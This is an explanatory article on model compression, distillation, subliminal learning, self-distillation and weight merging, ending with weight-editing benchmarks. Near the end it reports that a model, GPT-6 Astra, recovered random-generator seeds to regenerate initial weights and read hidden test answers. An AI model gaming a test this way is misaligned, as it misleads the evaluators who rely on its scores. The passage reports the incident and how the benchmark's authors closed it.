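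Much of the agent's performance comes from the library and the quick test. With 4-bit weights on one model, two simple search programs using the same library came within 0.1 points of the agent, but they did up to 1.2 points worse than it in the harder settings. The agent did 0.5 to 1.3 points worse with Nvidia's standard toolkit than with QDA.

Zhong and colleagues gave six agents more freedom. Each agent had to compress three models to two sizes each and write the code for running the results, with eight hours and one processor for each of the six tasks. Of the 36 compressed models, 29 passed the final tests, including all 18 with the looser size limits. The agents had to fit Qwen3.8-27B into 12 GiB or 8 GiB, which allows about 3.8 or 2.5 bits per weight:

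| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 61.4 |
| 12 GiB, standard GPTQ | 46.0% | 11.1 |
| 12 GiB, by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.7% | 16.7 |
| 8 GiB, standard GPTQ | 4.7% | 12.6 |
| 8 GiB, by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68.7% | 23.4 |

Sonnet's 12 GiB version got four more of the 150 questions right than the original, so it is probably no better. Both of Sonnet's versions were much slower than the original because their code takes so long to unpack the weights. A publicly released 12 GiB version reached 74.6 tokens per second, so a version this small can be fast, but speed did not count towards the agents' scores.

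In both studies, the agents compressed other models, so neither is an example of self-modification. The tools wouldn't prevent a model with access to its own weights from compressing a copy of itself. A later section covers attempts to have a model do this by reasoning alone, without calibration data. Repeated self-improvement would also require the compressed model to remain good enough to compress the next one, which Zhong and colleagues say still needs testing.

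## Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Nvidia used it to restore its Minitron models after pruning, and those students kept part of their teacher's weights. But a student can also be a completely different network, possibly from another company. In that case, distillation trains a second model to behave like the teacher and leaves the teacher's size and weights unchanged.

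### Soft targets and temperature

Ordinary training data labels each picture with only the correct answer, but a trained image classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one still many times higher than that of "carrot". They call such probabilities soft targets and use them to train the smaller model.

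The network first gives each answer i a score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a dog and gives "dog", "wolf" and "car" the scores 4, 2 and 0:

| Target for the student | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
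| Soft target, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Soft target, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Suppose the student starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. The slope of the error with respect to each score is proportional to the student's probability minus the target. With only the correct label as the target, training pushes "wolf" and "car" down equally hard. With the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, it pushes "wolf" down about two thirds as hard as "car" (0.216 versus 0.317), and at T = 2 only about a third as hard (0.089 versus 0.243). So the student learns from a single picture that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

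A higher temperature helps most when the teacher is very confident. With the scores 12, 6 and 0, the probabilities for "wolf" and "car" at T = 1 are about 0.0025 and 0.000006. Both are so close to zero that the difference between them would hardly affect training. At T = 6, the same scores give the probabilities in the last row of the table.

If the correct answers are available, the student can learn from both kinds of target:

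L = λT² · CE(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − λ) · CE(correct label, student at 1)

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit a target, and λ sets the balance between the soft targets and the correct labels. The factor T² is there because the slopes from the soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels than on the soft targets. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

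"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports a test of this method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained on the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit. The large network had been trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the small network gained some of the benefit even though it was trained only on unshifted images.

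In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 87% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about them from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. After they raised one number in the student, its general bias towards answering "3", it recognized 98.6%. They used the test images to choose the size of the increase, so the 98.6% is somewhat inflated.

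### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known distilled language models come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company passed this ability on to six much smaller models:

1. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each of a large number of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming.
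2. DeepSeek kept the correct solutions and discarded those that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 remained.
3. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, partly from the training data of an older model.
4. It fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on all 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning.

The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. They contained only text, so these students had no soft targets, but they were trained on the teacher's whole chain of reasoning, which is much more informative than a final answer. Using text also avoids the problem that models from different companies split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched directly.

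These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
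| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The second-to-last row shows a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's solutions. The distilled model of the same size scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. However, the distilled model benefited from R1's reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had to pay for first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation improves small models economically and effectively, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

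### Correcting the student's own attempts

R1's students practiced only on text that the teacher had written. In use, a model continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that never came up in training. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write and the teacher grade. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide from an AI company, compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster play, and the on-policy kind to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. It works like this:

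1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher processes that answer in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. For each token, a program subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. The difference is the penalty.
4. Gradient descent makes tokens with a high penalty less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is ln 50, or 3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the penalty is −0.18, a slight reward. The average penalty over the student's own text is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities:

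KL(student ‖ teacher) = E[log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)]

Reinforcement learning typically gives one grade for a whole answer, while the teacher model grades every token. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as only arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher most heavily penalized the phrases that started the wrong approach and barely penalized the wrong final answer, because it followed from the earlier text.

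According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), six small Qwen3 models learned first from text that larger models had written, then from corrections to their own attempts, a method called on-policy distillation. In the report's comparison, which Thinking Machines cites, a model solved 55.0% of the AIME problems after the first stage. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

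Thinking Machines got a similar result. A student with 8 billion parameters went from 60% to 70% on AIME after training on about 77,000 problems. Extrapolating from shorter runs, the company estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed two million problems and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

On-policy distillation cannot easily teach a student something entirely new, because the teacher can reward the right tokens only if the student produces them. Both companies therefore began with text from a stronger model.

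In 2026, developers also used the method to combine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten expert models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then having one student learn from all of them by minimizing

L = Σ_i w_i · KL(student ‖ expert_i)

where w_i is the weight that the developers give to expert i. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also had more than ten teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had two, one for reasoning and the use of tools, the other for helpfulness and safety. The training program picks a teacher for each answer according to the type of task.

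### What passes to the student

A Qwen model distilled from R1 keeps Qwen's architecture, and its weights are Qwen's weights after further training. It contains none of R1's weights. Hinton and colleagues point out that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to imagine moving that knowledge into a network of a different form. They suggest thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

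The student learns to imitate the larger model only from the examples it gets, so it may behave differently on other inputs. For example, the functions x and x³ give the same results for −1, 0 and 1, but for 2 they give 2 and 8. Tests that use only inputs like the training examples could easily miss such a difference.

Reasoning seems to pass to small students more easily than factual knowledge. R1's smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on graduate-level science questions, which require more facts. Raschka reports in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that this newer 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME but 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models score above 80%. Self-distillation was only one stage of its training, and nobody has measured how much that stage contributed. Both models probably lag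 on science questions because small models have less room for facts.

Thinking Machines also mentions an earlier finding that student models can pick up a teacher's style and confident tone without its accuracy. This is easy to overlook because the answers sound like the teacher's.

### Traits in unrelated data

Some traits can pass to a student through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

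1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers take the original model, without the instruction, and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They ask this student for its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

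The effect can be large. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose a toy network has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its output for numbers is a + b, and its liking for cats is b. Raising b to 1 creates a cat-loving teacher, but also changes its number output to 1. A student that starts from the same network is then trained to match only the number output. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, to 0.5, so the student ends up with half of the teacher's liking for cats. If the student had a different network, in which the liking for cats depended on a third weight, matching the numbers would not affect it.

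Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a mechanism consistent with this. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its hidden states in a particular direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's hidden states in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Preferences for animals for which no such direction worked, such as giraffes and frogs, didn't pass to the student either.

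Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappears when training can change all the weights. It also weakened when the system prompt differed between training and testing. With no system prompt, the wolf figure was only 12.9%. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect without LoRA, but in a much smaller model, so both results may be right.

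Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student do not strictly need the same starting weights. When they were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Cloud and colleagues' explanation therefore still accounts for most of the effect. Some of the largest gains between different models also came after training so long that the student got worse at ordinary text.

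Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, so the teacher's preference had apparently changed how often it picked certain numbers. In the OLMo models, the same replacement preserved only 5% to 36%.

On-policy distillation passed preferences for particular animals between different models more reliably, in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text never mentioned the preferred animal, so a developer who checked only the text would miss the transfer. The student learned the preference from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including the animal's name. In a related experiment, removing such names from the calculation greatly reduced the effect.

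*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also develop preferences related to the one they inherit from the teacher, and that these often grow more than the inherited one.

### A model that teaches a copy of itself

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student start as the same model, so the teacher needs some advantage for the student to learn anything. If both get the same input, they output the same probabilities, the KL divergence is zero, and gradient descent changes nothing.

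Usually the advantage is extra information. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use one model in both roles. As the student, it gets only the problem and writes an attempt. As the teacher, it gets the problem and the correct solution and grades each token of the attempt. Training reduces

KL( p(· | problem) ‖ p(· | problem, solution) )

Suppose the model gives a useful next step a probability of 0.2 without the solution and 0.7 with it. Training raises the 0.2 towards 0.7, so the trained copy can outperform the original when neither has the solution.

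The student's results depend on the kind of help the teacher gets. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared giving the teacher a correct solution with giving it a separate model's step-by-step criticism of the student's attempt. Training with criticism scored 5.27 points higher than training with the solution, and 16.11 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. They suggest that a different solution pushes the student to change even its correct steps, because the solution's wording and approach never quite match the student's.

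A teacher can also have an advantage without extra information. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks of the same design from different random starts. One network classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. A new network of the same size, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8%. Averaging cancels some of the individual networks' chance mistakes, so the student had better targets than any one of them could have provided.

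Training a model on selected good answers also works. In MASS, a model learned from the better records of its own work. Repeated self-training risks model collapse without an outside source of information or selection.

Self-distillation can also change a model's habits rather than its skills. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to reason more briefly this way, with no reward for correct answers and no loss of performance. But *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher model given written feedback also passes on preferences that were not part of the feedback. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that such unintended transfer is a particular risk for self-distillation, because the teacher and student start from the same weights.

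The student may also forget some of its general abilities. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 experiments that measured both what models learned and how well they kept these abilities. One important setting was how quickly the teacher's weights follow the student's. Faster updates helped up to a point, which depended on the task. Beyond that, the student learned less, probably because the teacher started to repeat the student's mistakes.

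Self-distillation counts as consolidation when it moves information from the prompt into the weights, as Cortex does with a manual. If the improved copy then replaces the original, it is reasonable to say the model has consolidated itself, because it supplied the training targets for its next version. As in SEAL, however, gradient descent calculates the new weights, and in these experiments people set up the training and provided the solutions or the critic.

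DeepSeek-R1's student models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained further, mostly on data R1 supplied. R1 itself did not change. Even if the students count as R1's successors, they are not compact copies of it. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest scores 33.8%, less than half of R1's 71.5%.

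## Merging several models into one

Distillation combines models through their outputs, while merging combines their weights by arithmetic, usually without any training. The result is one model of the same size as each parent. Merging suitable parents takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but merging unsuitable ones can produce a useless model. The cause of this failure is present even in a network with two hidden units.

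### Why averaging two networks usually fails

In network A, each hidden unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The hidden weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are also (1, −1):

f(x) = 1 · max(0, x) − 1 · max(0, −x)

For x = 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For x = −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the output is −3. The network computes f(x) = x.

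Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, with hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so it also computes f(x) = x. But averaging the two networks makes every weight 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

The cause is permutation symmetry, which means that neurons can be reordered without changing the network's function. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights put the same feature in the same place. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa calculate in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that even a small network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings.

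Researchers measure the problem by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. A fraction λ of the way from A to B, the toy network computes (1 − 2λ)²x, so it already gives only a quarter of the right answer at λ = 0.25. The loss barrier is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

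Two networks have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is about zero. Any mixture of them then works about as well as the parents.

### Aligning the neurons first

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained by gradient descent would be connected in this way if one first put their neurons in matching order. Git Re-Basin looks for that order. The fastest of its three methods uses only the weights:

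1. Choose a layer of network B and hold the others fixed.
2. Find the order of that layer's neurons that makes B's weights most similar to A's, as measured by multiplying corresponding weights and adding up the products. A standard algorithm solves this step exactly.
3. Go through the other layers in the same way, and repeat until no order changes.
4. Average A with the reordered B.

In the toy example, the products add up to −4 with B's neurons in their original order and 4 with them swapped, so the method swaps them. B is then identical to A, and so is the average of the two.

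Reordering one network's neurons to match another's takes seconds to a few minutes for real networks, although finding the best order for all layers at once is intractable in general. On handwritten digits, reordering removed the barrier, which is the rise in loss between the two networks' weights, and the merged network had a lower test error than either parent. Ainsworth and colleagues also removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

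That result required unusually wide networks. ResNets of normal width still had a barrier after alignment, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, alignment reduced the barrier by only 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also built two networks by hand that no reordering can connect. Successful alignment therefore seems to depend on having many neurons to match and on the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

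Merging more than two unrelated networks is even harder. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs. If the neurons of networks B and C are each reordered to match network A, B and C may still not match each other. Git Re-Basin's method for many networks aligns each one with the average of the rest, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that this average may be a bad network, such as one that outputs 0. That paper's method instead merges the networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs.

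### Why models with a common ancestor merge

Most language model merges avoid the problem of aligning neurons by combining models fine-tuned from the same base model. Each neuron starts with the same function in every model, and fine-tuning usually changes it very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning typically changed each weight by less than 0.002.

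Merging works better when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, because small changes combine almost as if the network were linear. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both weights starting at 1. Two people fine-tune it to multiply by 1.1, and one ends up with (1.1, 1) and the other with (1, 1.1). The average, (1.05, 1.05), multiplies by 1.1025, which is nearly right. If the target had been 4, the two might have ended up with (4, 1) and (1, 4). Their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies by 6.25 instead of 4. Sharing a starting point is therefore not enough if the models have moved far from it.

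*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when researchers add two sets of fine-tuning changes to one model, its internal features are roughly a combination of those in the two fine-tuned models. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that models that do better on their own tasks can produce a worse merged model. Language models fine-tuned for 2,048 steps scored 81.9% on their own tasks, compared with 78.2% after 256 steps, but every merging method tested did at least 2.4 points worse with the longer-trained models.

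### Four merging rules from 2022 and 2023

**Model soups.** Engineers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and delete the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the best version, tries adding the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the average does at least as well on reserved examples. These are the results for 72 versions of CLIP, an image model:

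| | ImageNet accuracy | Average on five unusual image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Average of all 72 models' outputs | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The uniform soup, which averages the weights of all 72 models, scored below the best single model on ImageNet, probably because some of the 72 were bad. The greedy soup, which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data doesn't fall, was nearly as accurate as averaging the outputs of all 72 models, which takes 72 times as much computation. A greedy soup of larger models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time.

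**Task arithmetic.** Soups combine models trained for the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined different skills by treating each as a change to the original weights θ₀. Subtracting θ₀ from a fine-tuned model's weights gives the task vector τᵢ, and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ

where λᵢ sets the strength of each skill. If a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in a mathematics model and 0.49 in a programming model, the two changes are +0.03 and −0.01. With λ = 1 for both, the merged weight is 0.52. With λ = ½ it is 0.51, the plain average. Merging a LoRA adapter into its model, as in MASS, amounts to adding one task vector with λ = 1.

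Merged models that combined two image-recognition skills kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task vector can also weaken a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

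**TIES.** Two task vectors can push the same weight in opposite directions and cancel out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with this in three steps:

1. Trim: keep the largest 20% of changes in each task vector and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes with that sign.

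Say four models changed a weight by +0.6, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.02. Trimming removes the last change, the total of the others is positive, and the average of the two positive changes is 0.5. A plain average of all four would have been 0.18. Yadav and colleagues compared the methods on a language model and an image model, each fine-tuned separately for several tasks:

| Average score | T5-Large (language) | ViT-L/14 (images) |
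|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| TIES, tuned | 76.9 | 86.0 |

TIES won, but it was still 11.2 and 7.5 points behind ordinary training on all the tasks together.

**DARE**, a method from Yu and colleagues, deletes a random fraction p of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, usually most of them, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, one change in ten remains and is multiplied by ten, so the expected effect on each neuron stays the same. The fine-tuned models they tested generally worked about as well with 90% of the changes gone, and some with 99% gone. Deleting changes also reduces how often merged models change the same weight. If two models each keep a random tenth of their changes, they overlap on only about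 1% of the weights.

A merge of an instruction-following model and a mathematics model scored 3.18% higher on grade-school word problems than the mathematics model alone. But DARE did not work on models that had been extensively trained further on general text, which changed their weights by around 0.03.

### Does any of this work on ordinary language models?

The early tests mostly combined specialists with clearly separate tasks. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) instead used 12 publicly available versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, including versions with overlapping or conflicting purposes. It merged random selections of each model's versions with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest method, reliably beat both the original model and every version that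 went into the merge, and the average gain was generally under 1%.

TIES stayed close to the original model, perhaps partly because Hitit and colleagues applied its changes at a tenth of full strength, which would keep any merge close to the original. But the other newer methods did not do much better, so handling conflicts carefully seems to help less with a mixed collection of models than it did in the original experiments.

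Larger models are easier to merge. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) found this in models with 1 to 64 billion parameters, and *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found it in models with 0.5 to 32 billion. The 2025 paper also found that the first few specialist models bring most of the benefit, with five or six of nine giving over 90% of the improvement. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for such diminishing returns, based on the limited room in the weights for changes that do not interfere with each other.

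### Merging in released models

Developers use merging for two purposes. The less ambitious one is to average checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from a single training run. With a constant step size, gradient descent keeps jumping around a good solution. A weight that should be 3 might alternate between 2.8 and 3.2, and averaging cancels the jumps. Engineers normally get the same effect by shrinking the steps at the end of training.

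Nvidia measured the benefit of merging checkpoints during the training of a 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). While the step size was constant, the best merge scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint on average across 12 benchmarks. The gap nearly vanished once the steps began to shrink, so merging was mostly useful for estimating the final model's quality early. Using merges instead of separate trial runs with shrinking steps could save up to about 16% of the computation for the original training. Nvidia still chose a merge as the final base model. ByteDance reports similar benefits in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) for models of several sizes, the largest with more than 100 billion parameters.

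Each OLMo 2 model is an average of checkpoints from several runs of the last stage of training. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model is the average of three checkpoints, and the two larger models are each the average of four.

The more ambitious purpose of merging is to combine specialist models. The best-documented example is *Command A* (2025), from the Canadian company Cohere. Separate teams trained experts in areas such as programming, safety and long documents, all from the same instruction-following model. Cohere averaged the experts' weights, trained a second set of experts from the result, and averaged those too. Engineers searched for the proportions by hand, using about 500 performance measures. More complicated methods, including task vectors, did not significantly improve the results.

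The teams also tried leaving out one expert at a time, which exposed "collisions" where one expert damaged another's skill. Some collisions came from only a small difference in formatting between the experts' training data. Cohere concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than how good each one was. The merged model still went through further training to repair flaws and adjust its tone.

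DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, also from 2025, combines parts of two DeepSeek models with the same ancestor (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). Its many small expert blocks come from the reasoning model R1, and everything else, including the attention layers, comes from the chat model V3-0324. The merged model worked without further training and did well in mathematics and programming, which suggests that the expert blocks contained much of what R1 had learned about reasoning.

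### Merging or distillation?

By 2026, several leading developers had turned to distillation to combine their specialist models, as DeepSeek did for V4. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the choice to a "see-saw effect", in which merging improves one skill and damages another. Plain averaging makes this hard to avoid because the models' shares must add up to 1, so increasing one model's share reduces the others'.

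A merged model can keep most of the gains of the specialist models it combines. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a merged Qwen3-8B kept 99.0% of the specialists' gains, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B kept 87.3%. Merged models also kept more when the specialists' fields overlapped less, averaging 96.6% compared with 87.9%. The trade-off between skills is therefore probably worst for small models and for skills that need the same weights.

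Merging and distillation can also be combined. Distillation works poorly when the student starts out too different from its teachers. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) therefore first adds the teachers' task vectors to the original model, then uses the merged model as the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise uses merging only to prepare for distillation.

### Searching for a recipe

Choosing the parents and proportions takes a lot of trial and error. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, handed this work to a search program at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It searched in two ways:

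- In the first, the program uses a combination of TIES and DARE, with separate settings for each layer that determine how many changes to keep and how strongly to apply them. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES generates a batch of settings, builds and tests the merged models, and moves the next batch towards the settings that scored well.
- In the second, the program leaves the weights alone and searches for a path through the layers. Text might pass through layer 5 of one model and then layer 9 of another.

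With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, the second search would have 65⁶⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁰⁹. Akiba and colleagues reduced the number by listing the layers in order and repeating the list a few times, so the program decided only whether to include each entry.

Merging Japanese-language and mathematics models produced a 7-billion-parameter model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese and beat some earlier 70-billion-parameter models on Japanese benchmarks. The original models only supplied the weights. People chose those models and the tests, and an algorithm chose the numerical settings for the merge and selected among the results by test score.

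Sakana's program only adjusted merging rules that people had written. A language model could also write the rule, since the rule is a short program and a benchmark can score the result without any training. This task suits a system like AlphaEvolve, although every candidate would need testing on a large model, and Cohere found that testing took more resources than merging. The next section covers how well a reasoning model can merge two networks by working out what their weights do.

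### When merging is not an option

Task arithmetic, like other methods that add or average weights, needs models with the same architecture. A list of 8 billion weights can't sensibly be added to a list of 27 billion. Stacking layers from different models partly avoids this limit, but the layers still have to be compatible, and hobbyists mostly reuse the few arrangements known to work.

Models with the same architecture but unrelated training need their neurons aligned before they can be merged. Git Re-Basin succeeded at this with image classifiers far smaller than today's language models, and Han and colleagues mention later work that extends linear mode connectivity to transformers. But a company that wanted to combine a Llama and a Qwen model would do much better to distill both into a third model.

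A merged model can score below all of its parents, even when they are good, so someone has to test it. A greedy soup can always fall back on the best single model, so it scores at least as well as that model on the reserved examples used to choose which models to include. It could still do worse on problems that weren't used for that choice.

### Several models that stay separate

Most systems of cooperating models never produce a single set of weights, although people sometimes call any such cooperation merging. Averaging the outputs of the toy networks A and B gives x, the correct answer, whereas averaging their weights gave 0. Such an ensemble works with any models that answer the same question, related or not, but it has to run all of them.

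A router sends each question to one specialist. This avoids interference, because every specialist keeps its own weights, but all the specialists have to be available. Five models with 27 billion 16-bit weights each take up 270 GB in total, while a merge of the five takes up 54 GB. Mixture-of-experts models also have a router, but their experts are parts of one network and are usually trained together from the start.

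Models can also work together by exchanging messages, as the copies in MASS do. MASS changes only the copies' prompts. If the group performs poorly, an engineer can replace one model without changing the others. To remove one parent from a merged model, an engineer needs the parent's task vector or the original weight files, and must know how strongly the merge applied that vector.

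## How well models compress, merge and repair networks by reasoning

Standard methods for compressing and merging models rely on sample data, further training or repeated tests. In November 2026, two benchmarks tested how well language models can do such work by analyzing a network's weights instead, without any training. Their compression results look contradictory. On Stanford's Weight Engineering Benchmark (WEBench), GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the compression tests. On the University of Southern Mississippi's WeightBench, no model scored above 0.24 out of 1 for compression.

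### The rules of WEBench

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, describe 210 tasks covering ten operations, including compressing, merging and repairing networks. The networks are small, so size alone can't explain a failure. Those that learned from data have at most about 400,000 weights. Each task has at least three instances, usually with different networks, and Astra attempts each one once in a new conversation. It gets a written task and the weight files, and can write Python programs to analyze them, under three main rules:

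- It may run a network at most 50 times, on inputs of its choice.
- It may not fit, which means choosing an answer by reducing an error measured on a network's outputs. This rules out gradient descent and distillation.
- It submits one answer and gets no feedback from the hidden test.

Before an instance counts, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani check that a passing answer exists, that simple standard methods fail, that guessing works less than 1% of the time, and that nothing in the files reveals the answer. The last check proved necessary because Astra tried to recover the random seed behind a network's initial weights on 25 instances of early tasks and succeeded on 15. In one case it solved equations for all 19,968 bits of the random number generator's state, regenerated the initial weights and read off the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these instances and rebuilt the tasks.

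A failure counts only if a permitted method has been shown to solve that same instance. This rule excluded 149 failures, and counting them would lower Astra's overall pass rate from 83% to 76%. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also kept increasing the difficulty of the tasks to find out where Astra would fail, so the pass rates apply to these tasks, not to weight editing in general.

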